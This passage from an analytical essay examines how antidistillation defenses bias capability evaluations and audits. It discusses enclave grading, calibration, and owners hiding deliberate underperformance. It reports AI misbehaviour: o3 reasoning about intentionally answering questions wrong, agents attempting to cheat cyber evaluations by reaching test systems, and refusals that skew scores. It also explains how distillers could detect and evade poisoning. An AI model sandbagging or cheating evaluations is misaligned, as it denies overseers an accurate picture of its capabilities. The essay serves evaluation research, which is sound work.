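The agencies advise altering responses only for suspected distillers, which makes the poisoning easier to detect. A distiller with many accounts can send the same questions through several of them and compare the answers. If poisoning lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 85% on one account but not on another, sending about 700 questions with known answers through each would give the distiller an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 90% to 89% would take about 15,000 questions per account, a small fraction of the millions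 sent in a campaign.

Checking the answers would not reveal a defense that alters only the reasoning, but the distiller could detect one by training a small student on a sample from each account and comparing the results. *s1* showed that such trial runs are quick, and doing them regularly would expose the deception much earlier than Ngo and Chattopadhyay hope. The distiller could then discard the data from poisoned accounts without knowing how the poison worked.

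The agencies also describe automated failover, in which software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The same software could presumably switch when output quality falls. Hidden poisoning might still waste some of a distiller's money, but the distiller may soon notice it.

### Effects on customers and evaluators

The best-documented silent change to a commercial model's answers targeted AI development rather than distillation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that limited its help on tasks such as building training systems for large language models or designing AI chips. According to the company's system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguards could modify the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or make a small change to its weights, all without telling users. The model's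 interventions against distillation, by contrast, were visible, according to the card.

SemiAnalysis and others called the hidden safeguards "secret sabotage", and Anthropic then apologized two days after the release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Willison notes that the company then walked back the policy.

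Anthropic had estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share would have been much higher in a test of whether the model could speed up AI research, because such a test consists largely of the requests that the safeguards targeted. The evaluator could have underestimated the model's capabilities without any sign that the safeguards had affected the results. Antidistillation could cause the same problem, because an evaluator who sends many difficult, similar prompts and asks for detailed reasoning looks a lot like a distiller.

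Visible measures also have drawbacks. 许 reports that preserved thinking required some developers to update their software. Anthropic's extraction classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers can still be charged for legitimate requests that are blocked.

Small error rates add up in tests of agents. If an attempt at a task takes 50 requests, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of attempts will have at least one, or about 20 in a test with 400 attempts. Counting these as failures would lower a true score of 50% to about 47.5%. The evaluator can see which requests were blocked and repeat those attempts, which wouldn't be possible if the system silently changed its outputs instead. But the 0.1% rate may not apply to evaluators, because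 the classifier looks for requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside special tags, and some tests ask models to put their reasoning in tags.

There is no documented case of a deployed antidistillation measure changing a score obtained by an outside evaluator or benchmark runner, and no provider appears to have published a commitment to give evaluators unaltered outputs. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because evaluators would find a silent change only if they looked for it. They could run the same test through a known evaluation account and an anonymous one, but with 400 attempts on each, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more.

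The documented loss to evaluators is that they can inspect less. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to understand what an agent is doing, since a trace often gives the first sign that the agent is going astray. Summaries create the same problem for an evaluator who wants to know how a model found a flag, even if the score is correct.

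## Measurements of how far the defended model's own score moves

Commercial providers haven't published how their anti-distillation measures affect test scores. Researchers who design defenses usually report the defended teacher's accuracy next to the student's, to show that customers would still get a usable model. The difference between the teacher's scores with and without the perturbation also estimates the score bias.

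The table lists the main results. Dao and colleagues give no score for their adapter method, CALA, at zero strength, so its baseline in the table is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9. Jiang reports most losses as proportions, and the corresponding scores in the table are calculated from them.

| Study | Defense | Test | Off | On | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling | GSM8K | 87.2% | 82.1% | −5.1 |
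| Allouah and colleagues | Product of experts | GSM8K | 87.2% | 81.6% | −5.6 |
| Allouah and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling | MATH | 61.8% | 61.2% | −0.6 |
| Allouah and colleagues | Product of experts | MATH | 61.8% | 60.1% | −1.7 |
| Hartman and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling, four strengths | GSM8K | 88.9% | 38.6% to 11.4% | −50.3 to −77.5 |
| Hartman and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling, same strengths | MATH | 54.7% | 53.8% to 40.2% | −0.9 to −14.5 |
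| Hartman and colleagues | Sentence deletion | GSM8K | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0 |
| Dao and colleagues | CALA, four strengths | GSM8K | 89.4% | 89.4% to 68.2% | 0 to −21 |
| Ma, Yeoh and colleagues | Rewriting by a 120-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.6% | +2.8 |
| Ma, Yeoh and colleagues | Rewriting by the teacher itself | GSM8K | 88.8% | 88.1% | −0.7 |
| Jiang | Heavy paraphrasing | HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 87.2% | −11.6 |
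| Jiang | 30% wrong responses | MATH, 500 problems | 78.4% | 60.0% | −18.4 |
| Jiang | Cut off at 1,024 tokens | MATH, 500 problems | 78.4% | 75.2% | −3.2 |
| Jiang | Reasoning removed | MATH, 500 problems | 78.4% | 12.6% | −65.8 |

The two 5-point drops on GSM8K are too large to be noise, since Allouah and colleagues averaged three runs and the standard errors are below half a point. On MATH, the 0.6-point drop could be chance, but the 1.7-point drop is nearly three times its standard error.

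These losses depend partly on how strong a defense the researchers chose. Allouah and colleagues tried many strengths and picked settings at which both defenses left the teacher with a similar, reasonable accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues chose strengths that reduced their teacher's accuracy on the distillation questions by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level, and they think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept. A model owner in an evaluation could choose a weaker setting but would get less protection.

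The undefended score also depends on the set-up. Allouah and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter teacher at 61.8% on MATH, while Hartman and colleagues measured the same teacher at 54.7%. That gap is bigger than any caused by the mild defenses, and differences in prompts, length limits and sampling settings probably explain it. To estimate bias, an evaluator therefore has to measure the defended and undefended scores in the same set-up instead of taking the undefended score from a published paper.

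### Why a safe setting on one test may not be safe on another

Hartman and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling with $\lambda = 0.08$ lowered the teacher's MATH score by less than 1 point but cut its GSM8K score from 88.9% to 38.6%. Similarly, in single runs at four strengths, Dao and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy fell from 89.7% at the mildest to 64.8% at the strongest, while MATH accuracy stayed between 58% and 60%.

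This is probably because the gradient the perturbation is based on also varies in size between tasks. If an owner had tuned the defense on MATH and a rival's secret test had resembled GSM8K, the model's score would have fallen by half without warning.

At a fixed temperature, raising CALA's strength setting from 0.25 to 0.80 lowered the average GSM8K score by 9.5 points. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the score by another 11.7 points and made it vary much more between runs. Near such a sharp drop, a small calibration error could give the model's owner a large bias in the score.

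Dao and colleagues also tested the defended teacher on GPQA, which consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, although they had trained the adapter only on mathematics. The teacher scored 39.8%, 37.9% and 36.9% at the three milder settings. At the strongest it scored 23.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Judging from the percentages, the test probably had only about 100 questions, so the small differences among the milder settings mean little. The drop at the strongest setting is probably real, which suggests that a defense trained on one subject can reduce a model's score in another to about chance.

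### Simple edits that break the answer

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang measured how much each of the nine simple defenses degraded the teacher's outputs for its own users. Most losses were small in conversation but varied widely on other tasks. Light and moderate paraphrasing left the teacher's mathematics score unchanged but lowered its programming score by 9% to 10%. The paraphrasing model renamed variables, rearranged logic and broke the handling of unusual inputs, despite instructions to keep the program correct.

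In tests of hacking ability, the graded output may be a script or an exploit. A paraphraser could break a working exploit, and the evaluator would then wrongly record that the model had failed.

Replacing 30% of the responses with deliberately wrong ones had the opposite pattern. It lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 23.5% but its programming score by only 1.2%. Jiang suggests that the teacher's code was so robust that programs meant to be wrong often still passed. So even with a defense this crude, an owner can't calculate the bias from the share of outputs it alters.

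The largest loss in the study was the teacher's drop from 78.4% to 12.6% when the defense removed the reasoning. The editing step probably deleted many of the answers too, or left them in a form that the grader couldn't read. Jiang instead argues that removing the reasoning destroys the teacher's accuracy, but his defense edits a response that the teacher has already finished, and removing the explanation doesn't make a correct answer wrong. Sentence deletion, which always keeps the final answer, didn't lower the teacher's score on an answer-only test. The 66-point loss is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between the edit and the grader than of an unavoidable drop in accuracy.

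### When the score goes up

Trace rewriting can raise the defended teacher's score. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports gains of about 3 points on GSM8K, about 22 on MATH and as much as 34.7 on MMLU-Pro. The higher scores are misleading, because rewriting a 7-billion-parameter model's traces doesn't make the model that much more capable.

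The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues attribute the gains to this model correcting the teacher's mistakes, and their comparison of model sizes supports this. On GSM8K, the teacher scored 88.8% without rewriting, 91.6% when gpt-oss-120b rewrote its traces, 89.3% when a 20-billion-parameter model did, and 88.1% when it rewrote its own. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, its score went from 93.5% to 93.3%.

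So the gain appeared only when the rewriter was larger than the teacher. The score of 91.6% is about three-fifths of the way from the teacher's score alone to gpt-oss-120b's, and it partly measures the rewriter. The paper doesn't give the rewriter's own scores on MATH or MMLU-Pro, so the same calculation isn't possible there, but a gain of more than 30 points is unlikely to come from the teacher.

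The rewriter had enough information to do this. Its instructions included only the teacher's trace, not the original question, but a trace usually restates the problem. On the harder tests, the teacher had to stop after 2,048 tokens, so the rewriter may have finished solutions that the limit cut off. Allouah and colleagues found that the GSM8K traces released by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a median length of two words, which left little to grade except the answer that the rewriter had kept or changed.

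A frontier developer would probably have no model stronger than its own to use as a rewriter. In the two results with a rewriter as large as the teacher, the score shifted by −0.7 and −0.2 points, which is within sampling error. This is encouraging only for school mathematics, which is easy for both models. On a task at the edge of its ability, a rewriter could "correct" an unusual but valid solution and lower the score.

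### Answers that the test forces

Most of these scores depend on answer forcing. When the model finishes its trace or reaches the length limit, the test software appends a fixed phrase, such as "Final Answer" with an opening bracket, and the model writes up to 32 more tokens to complete it. The grader reads only the text inside the brackets. Allouah and colleagues adopted this method from the original experiments on antidistillation sampling, as did Ma, Yeoh and colleagues. Dao and colleagues used a similar one.

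Forcing a final answer is useful because reasoning models often keep checking their work until they reach their token limit. In one example from Allouah and colleagues, the undefended teacher worked out that 24 airplane seats would stay empty, confirmed the result several times, and reached the 1,024-token limit during its closing summary. Without forcing, a grader looking for a marked answer would have marked the model wrong on a problem it had solved.

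But forcing also produces correct answers from defended traces that have become incoherent. In an example from Dao and colleagues, a teacher using antidistillation sampling worked out, with stray words interrupting its reasoning, that a farmer needed two more cows. It then wrote "Piston" about 300 times. When the software prompted it for a final answer, the teacher wrote "2", and the grader marked it correct.

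An invented example shows how much of a drop in score forcing can hide. Suppose the undefended teacher finishes 95 of 100 traces and gets 86 of those right, and forcing produces correct answers on three of the other five. Its score is 89%. The defended teacher finishes only 70 traces and gets 62 right, and forcing produces correct answers on 22 of the other 30, for a score of 84%. The reported bias is −5 points. Without forcing, the scores would be 86% and 62%, and the bias would be −24 points.

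Forcing can also create or cancel a shift. Product-of-experts traces are often much shorter than ordinary ones, so fewer of them reach the length limit. If finished traces score higher than interrupted ones, the defended teacher gains an advantage that would disappear if both teachers had a longer limit. The defense may therefore lower scores on GSM8K and MATH more than the measurements show, but nobody has repeated the test with a longer limit.

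What the score measures also depends on which model completes the forced answer. The papers describe the added phrase but don't specify whether the perturbation stays on for the last 32 tokens. If it switches off, the score measures how well the undefended teacher answers from a perturbed trace. The description of the rewriting experiments doesn't specify whether the teacher or the rewriter completes the answer.

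Agent tests have no good equivalent of answer forcing. If a model starts repeating itself halfway through a hacking task, the test software can prompt it for the flag, but the model can't give a string it hasn't found. Mathematics scores measured with answer forcing therefore probably understate how much the same perturbation would bias a capture-the-flag score.

### Small shifts near a limit and over long tasks

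A bias of a few points can change the result when the evaluator compares the score with a fixed limit. Suppose two governments agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least 50% of a set of tasks, and the model's true rate is 53%. With 200 independent questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the model has about a 20% chance of scoring below the limit if its outputs are unaltered. A downward bias of 5 points, about what Allouah and colleagues measured on GSM8K, lowers the expected score to 48% and raises that chance to about 71%.

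A larger test makes this worse because it reduces noise without removing the bias, so the evaluator becomes more confident in the biased figure. With 2,000 questions, the chance of a wrong result would be about 0.4% without the bias and 96% with it.

Upward bias causes the opposite mistake, where the owner might have to restrict a model whose true rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 47%, the model has about a 20% chance of reaching the limit on an unaltered test of 200 questions. Trace rewriting raised the score on GSM8K by 2.8 points, and the same increase here would raise that chance to about 48%.

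Long tasks can magnify a small perturbation. As an illustration, not a measurement, suppose that a defense ruins 0.5% of an agent's steps and that the agent can't recover from any of these errors. Over 100 steps, the share of attempts that survive is

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61.$$

A model that would have solved 53% of the tasks would then solve only about 32%. The assumed loss of 0.5% per step isn't extreme. Antidistillation sampling left the teacher with about 94% of its normal GSM8K accuracy, which is a loss of about 1.2% per step if a typical problem takes five steps.

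Real agents recover from some errors. If the agent noticed and repaired four out of five errors, the loss would be 0.1% per step and about 90% of the attempts would survive. But a perturbation acts on every token, so it could also damage the repairs. The result depends on how often a defended agent recovers, which the studies of short mathematics problems don't measure.

### Right answers with poor transcripts

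A model's transcript can lose its value as evidence even when its score stays the same. Dao and colleagues call it "anti-distillation hacking" when a defended teacher gives the right answer after incoherent reasoning. They had another language model rate the fluency of GSM8K traces from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the answers were correct. At a teacher accuracy of about 79% to 80%, traces from CALA averaged 88 and those from antidistillation sampling averaged 65. At the strongest settings, the averages fell to 79 and 37.

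Because fluent text can still be hard to check, Allouah and colleagues rated traces for auditability, meaning whether a reader could verify the reasoning. On their scale, a 1 means the trace contains no reasoning to check, and a 5 means a reader can identify every step, see its relevance and check it. Long and short traces can earn the same rating. An AI judge gave the highest ratings to more product-of-experts traces than antidistillation traces on both GSM8K and MATH.

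A person rated 30 of the traces on the same scale without knowing which teacher had written each one. The judge's ratings differed from the person's by 0.4 points on average and were 0.13 points higher overall. That is good agreement, but the sample is small, and school and contest mathematics traces are much easier to check than the record of a hacking attempt.

A readable trace can still show a different method from the undefended teacher's. In one problem, the undefended teacher derived a general formula and then used it, while the product-of-experts teacher substituted the numbers directly and got the same answer. Both methods are valid, but an evaluator who reads transcripts to learn how a model solves problems would be learning about a mixture of the teacher and a small proxy student.

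The most careful check is an audit by Dao and colleagues. For each of 50 GSM8K problems, they compared a trace from CALA with one from antidistillation sampling, at a teacher accuracy of about 79%. The auditors didn't know which method had produced which trace. They counted a trace as valid if its substantive steps were correct, its answer followed from them, and it was complete enough to verify.

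| Result | CALA | Antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Valid trace | 36 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Correct answer, invalid trace | 6 of 42 | 9 of 40 |

The difference between the methods could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.33$). The number of correct answers without valid support matters more to an evaluator. If only correct answers with valid traces earned credit, the antidistillation score would fall from 80% to 62% and the CALA score from 84% to 72%. The undefended teacher also makes mistakes, and the auditors didn't examine any of its traces, so nobody knows how many of these faults the defenses caused.

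In the tests by Hartman and colleagues, sentence deletion damaged GSM8K traces even more than MATH ones, although the model's score stayed the same. An AI judge's average rating of the traces fell from 4.89 out of 5 to 1.73 with up to 15 deletions, and to 1.06 with up to 30. GSM8K traces are short, so these limits let the method delete most of the reasoning.

Automatic measures of quality can miss such damage. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues calculated the perplexity of traces from several defenses, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. Traces from DOGe's retrained output layer were full of repeated phrases, which are very easy to predict, so their perplexity was 1.42, apparently better than the originals' 2.33. An AI judge gave them 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals.

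The same judge gave rewritten traces 3.83, almost as high as the originals. But those traces came from MATH, and the nearly empty rewritten traces that Allouah and colleagues found came from GSM8K, so a good rating on one benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee usable transcripts on another.

### Tests that nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured the score bias of an antidistillation method on a test for dangerous capabilities, or on any task where an agent uses tools over many steps. The measurements above come from mathematics, exam questions, short programs and conversation. Most of the teachers had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 120 billion.

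The teachers also solved most GSM8K problems and at least half of the MATH problems, so their average scores are weak evidence about the rare successes that matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities.

The averages also don't show which answers changed, as was the case with the defended image classifiers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular attack needs the bias on that task, and none of these studies reports it.

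## Evaluation protocols that alter transcripts without touching the score

A perturbation can bias a score only if its effects reach the grader. Evaluators can prevent this by grading the output before perturbing it, or by perturbing only the parts that the grader doesn't use. Otherwise, they have to estimate the bias and correct for it.

| Design | State of development |
|---|---|
| Grade the raw outputs inside the enclave, then alter the copy that leaves it | Researchers have built the grading step, but the altering step is an untested idea |
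| Keep the answer and alter only the reasoning | Researchers have built such methods and tested them on mathematics and exam questions |
| Measure the bias by running a public test with and without the perturbation | Researchers often measure both scores, but using the difference to correct a secret test is an untested idea |
| Corrupt a known share of the answers and correct the score for it | Untested idea |

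No published trial of a verified evaluation appears to have used antidistillation or any other output perturbation.

### Grading before perturbing

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of the grading step. The enclave first issues an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running. Once both sides have checked it, the owner sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions and grading code. The enclave then runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a statement that ties this result to hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model, the code and the questions.

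The two sides could also agree on software that would alter a copy of each raw transcript after the grader had marked the original, then release the altered copy. The alteration would not bias the score at all, however badly it damaged the transcript, because the grader would never see the altered copy.

Scoring the original transcript and releasing an altered copy works for methods that edit a finished transcript, such as sentence deletion. Antidistillation sampling changes the tokens as the model writes them, so there is no unaltered transcript to grade. The owner would have to run the model once without the defense to get a score, then again with it to produce a transcript for release. The evaluator would then receive a transcript of a different attempt and, in a capture-the-flag task, couldn't use it to see how the model found the flag in the graded attempt.

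The design also needs an automatic grader, and the first test of a proprietary model on a secret benchmark didn't have one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran inside an enclave and answered unpublished questions on hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The paper's diagram shows only overall scores reaching the evaluator, but in the experiment, staff at AVERI, a nonprofit auditing institute, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test. The trial therefore protected the questions and the model's weights, but did nothing to stop the evaluator from training on the answers. A 2024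 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had less to protect, since it ran the public model GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset.

Automatic graders make mistakes too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug that understated one model's result by 16% and an overly strict answer check that understated another's by 17%. If the enclave deleted the raw transcripts, nobody could find such errors afterwards. It would be safer to keep encrypted originals that the two sides can open only together.

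The enclave could also commit to those originals without revealing them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how one signature can cover many outputs. The enclave hashes each output, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and signs it. With 400 transcripts, proving that a disputed original was the one graded would require only nine other hashes.

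The evaluator's grading code is also a risk to the owner, because it could hide pieces of a transcript in the result. A fixed result format limits how much the code can hide. If the enclave releases only a pass or a fail for each of 400 attempts, the result carries at most 400 bits, enough for about 50 characters of text.

Enclaves no longer have to be slow, but the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had no GPU and generated 1.84 tokens per second. At that rate, an agent transcript of 40,000 tokens would have taken about six hours. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. It scored 51.4% on 500 MMLU questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on ordinary hardware. Outside the enclave, the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6%, so compression probably lowered the score more than the enclave did. An evaluator who worries about a 5-point bias from a perturbation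 should therefore also check which version of the model ran.

Trask and colleagues used a graphics chip with enclave support and reported overhead below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacles. Perturbing the model's outputs would add code to review.

### Keeping the answer and altering the reasoning

If people must grade the outputs, the owner can release the exact answer with altered reasoning. The enclave can compare the answer before and after the edit, character by character, and reject any edit that changed it. The score then stays correct as long as the grader considers only the answer. Sentence deletion already works this way. Trace rewriting would need the check, because the rewriting model sometimes corrected the teacher's answers. Hartman and colleagues also mention SGRE, which edits the structure and wording of finished traces while preserving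 the accuracy of the answers.

For a hacking agent, the flag alone is a poor record of what happened. The owner could also leave the commands unaltered and change only the reasoning between them. The evaluator could then rerun the commands on a fresh copy of the target machine and check that they lead to the flag. This would fail on some tasks, such as attacks that depend on timing. Another drawback is that the commands are probably good training material, as programs seem to be.

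The main drawback is that the reasoning may contain the evidence the evaluator most needs. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should deliberately answer some incorrectly. In another, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A grader that saw only the answer couldn't have known that o3 had considered it. Hartman and colleagues' method deletes expressions of doubt first and plans second, so it could easily remove a plan to fail.

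### Calibrating with paired runs

The bias of a defense with adjustable strength is easy to measure, because the same program can run a public test once with the perturbation off and once with it on.

Let $u$ be the share of questions that the model gets right only without the perturbation, and $w$ the share that it gets right only with it. With $n$ questions, the estimated bias and its standard error are

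$$\hat{b} = w - u, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{u + w - \hat{b}^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose 8% of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. The estimated bias is −5 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. Using different questions for the two runs would have raised the standard error to about 2.2 points for scores near 60%. Adding the 5 points back to a score from 400 secret questions would raise that score's standard error only from about 2.5 points to 2.7.

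This correction assumes that the bias is the same on both tests, but a given setting of antidistillation sampling can do far more damage on one benchmark than on another. Public questions may also have leaked into the model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it tested. A model that has memorized an answer may give it despite the perturbation, so a public test could understate the bias.

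A random sample of the secret questions would be a better calibration set. But if the enclave can run the undefended model on secret questions, it can grade the model's answers to all of them, and the score needs no correction. Paired calibration is therefore most useful when the evaluator has to test the model through the owner's service. There the owner can recognize the public test and apply a weaker perturbation to it.

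### Correcting for a known corruption rate

Some perturbations have an effect that the evaluator can calculate in advance. Suppose agreed software replaces each answer with a wrong one with probability $c$. If the model's true success rate is $t$, the expected share that the grader marks correct is

$$m = (1-c)\,t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{m}{1-c}.$$

With 15% of the answers replaced and 51% marked correct, the true rate is $0.51/0.85 = 60\%$.

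The correction makes the result less precise. With 400 questions, the standard error of the 51% is 2.5 points, and dividing by 0.85 raises it to 2.9. An undefended test with a true rate of 60% would have had a standard error of 2.4 points, so matching its precision would take about 44% more questions. The software could lower the corrected standard error to 2.7 points by replacing exactly 60 randomly chosen answers instead of deciding separately whether to replace each one.

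The formula works only if the actual corruption rate matches the agreed rate, corruption is independent of difficulty, and every replacement is marked wrong. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail. In every row, the model's true accuracy is 60% and the evaluator corrects for 15% corruption. In the rows on difficulty, the model solves all of the easier half of the test and 20% of the harder half.

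| What actually happens | Marked correct | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 51% | 60% |
| The owner replaces 25% of the answers | 45% | 53% |
| All replacements fall on the easier half | 45% | 53% |
| All replacements fall on the harder half | 57% | 67% |
| A third of the replacements pass anyway | 56% | 66% |

The evaluator can verify the rate only if the software that draws the random numbers runs inside the enclave. The last row is a realistic concern for code, because Jiang found that programs meant to be wrong often passed their tests.

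Even when the average is perfectly corrected, the results for individual tasks can still be misleading. In the example, about 18% of the recorded failures would be tasks that the model had solved. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the model could carry out a particular attack couldn't rely on a single recorded failure to rule it out.

The protection is also weak, and probably negligible, because students can learn well even from traces with many wrong answers. This design does have the simplest correction of the four.

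### Telling a defense from deliberate underperformance

An owner who controls the perturbation can also use it to make the model look less capable. If a success rate of 50% or more triggers extra safeguards and the model solves 212 of 400 hacking tasks, the owner can avoid the safeguards by spoiling only 13 successes. If the owner and the evaluator have agreed to a perturbation, the owner can blame those failures on it.

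Research on audits of automated decisions has examined a similar problem, in which a company gives auditors different answers from those it gives customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that in a 400-question test of whether a system treats two equally large groups alike, changing two answers can hide a difference of 1 percentage point. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the service look cleaner to the regulators.

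One way to catch such changes is to plant questions whose honest answers the auditor already knows. If the company alters $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ planted questions has a probability $q$ of going unrecognized, the chance of catching at least one change is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

In the hacking example, the evaluator could plant 20 tasks it knew the model could solve reliably. If the owner spoiled 13 of the 212 successes without recognizing any of the planted tasks, the evaluator would have a 72% chance of catching the owner.

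An agreed perturbation makes this check much weaker. If the software may replace 15% of the answers, one wrong answer to a planted task proves nothing. The evaluator would have to notice that the failure rate on those tasks had risen from 15% to about 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the evaluator would need more than 300 planted tasks, which is more than the model solved in the whole test.

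Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test questions among many others. The company being audited answers all of them, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve only the answers it wants without revealing which ones. To change the result, the company then has to falsify many more answers, which makes the tampering easier to catch. But hiding the questions would not stop the company from making the model worse at every task, as a strong perturbation does.

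To detect a general handicap, the evaluator needs a reference to compare the answers with. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that an auditor needs prior knowledge of what honest answers would look like. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) argues that when the company is the auditor's only source of answers, no number of queries can replace an outside reference. A new frontier model may have no such reference, because nobody outside the company knows what it can do. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that regulators need more than the ability to send questions and read answers.

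Attestation can solve this problem if it covers every setting that affects the outputs. The signed record has to include the perturbation code, the perturbation's strength, the proxy student, the stored gradient and the source of random numbers. Even small differences in settings can matter, since raising $\lambda$ from 0.0316 to 0.05 tripled the teacher's loss of accuracy in the experiment by Javaheri and colleagues. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes a base model and its adapter in the same attested hash, and the same approach could cover the adapter in CALA, the method of Dao and colleagues.

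A signed record identifies the software that ran, but the evaluator still has to judge whether that software is harmless. For instance, an owner could calculate the stored gradient on hacking tasks, which would make the perturbation favor tokens that make a model worse at hacking. The evaluator therefore has to approve the settings before the test and should see their effect on some of its own tasks. Attestation also can't rule out that the owner trained the model to fail such tests.

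The Google trial also shows how much trust an enclave still requires. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and signed the attestation reports. The evaluator also had to accept some proprietary code that it couldn't inspect. AVERI agreed to this, but a rival government probably wouldn't.

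### The case for reading unaltered transcripts

Evaluators have good evidence that scores alone can mislead. Kirgis and colleagues examined the transcripts of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. They found faults in 25 of the tasks, including instructions that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous requests, and errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the models' average rate of solving a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was inevitable because they began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, but they checked each fault by hand, so the finding still holds.

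The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. The institute studied 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A score would count these as failures of ability, although the model might succeed if someone removed the safeguards.

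Transcripts can also expose scores that are too high. In later cyber evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that every model it analyzed sometimes tried to cheat. One ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with a benchmark had real test examples in its instructions. The researchers discovered this only from the transcripts, after they had finished testing the agent.

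An evaluator could have detected some of these problems from altered transcripts, since a refusal may survive rewriting and a database error message isn't reasoning. But if a step was missing, the evaluator wouldn't know whether the model or the defense had left it out.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* partly supports the evaluators. It belongs to a voluntary code of practice that helps providers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Providers that sign the code promise to minimize the risk that a test understates what a model can do. They also promise evaluators adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to raw outputs and chains of thought (the reasoning traces), and enough resources to inspect results for bugs and refusals that might lower the score.

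A perturbation that lowered the score would be hard to reconcile with those promises. One that altered only the released reasoning might be acceptable, because "as appropriate" is open to interpretation and, under the chapter, providers should weigh deeper access against the model's security. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. The chapter also bars providers from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission, so an owner would probably need that permission to rewrite transcripts outside an enclave.

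Evaluators often get much less than the code describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they rarely if ever receive a model's reasoning, and that in some trials that did include it, they received only fixed examples.

### The owner's case and the alternative of withholding

The owner objects that a few hundred unaltered transcripts may be enough to train a competitor. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to raise concerns about trade secrets and privacy, and they recommend redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators. The EU code similarly requires outside evaluators to protect confidential information. These safeguards suit a neutral auditor but not a rival, because the owner wants to keep the transcripts from rivals and a promise not to train on 400 of them would be hard to enforce.

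The owner could instead withhold the transcripts and have the enclave release only the scores. This protects the reasoning better than any perturbation, because a distiller receives no text to clean or reweight. It also avoids disputes over whether the defense lowered the score, but it leaves the evaluator with no transcript to check.

Perturbing transcripts is better than withholding them only if the altered versions still help human readers while teaching a student model little. There is little evidence that transcripts can do both. The rewritten traces that harmed student models most contained almost no reasoning, while the more readable ones from CALA and product-of-experts sampling gave weaker protection once distillers filtered or reweighted them. Summaries involve the same trade-off between helping readers and preventing distillation.

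Releasing a small sample of unaltered transcripts looks more promising to me, although nobody appears to have tested it between rivals. The enclave would grade everything, release perhaps 30 transcripts chosen at random after the test, and keep the rest sealed. If the model refused in 10% of its attempts, the evaluator would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one refusal. For a problem that affected 1% of attempts, the chance would be 26%. The owner would give away fewer than half as many transcripts as the 78 in *LIMI*, and could lower the risk further by letting the evaluator's staff read them on site without taking copies.

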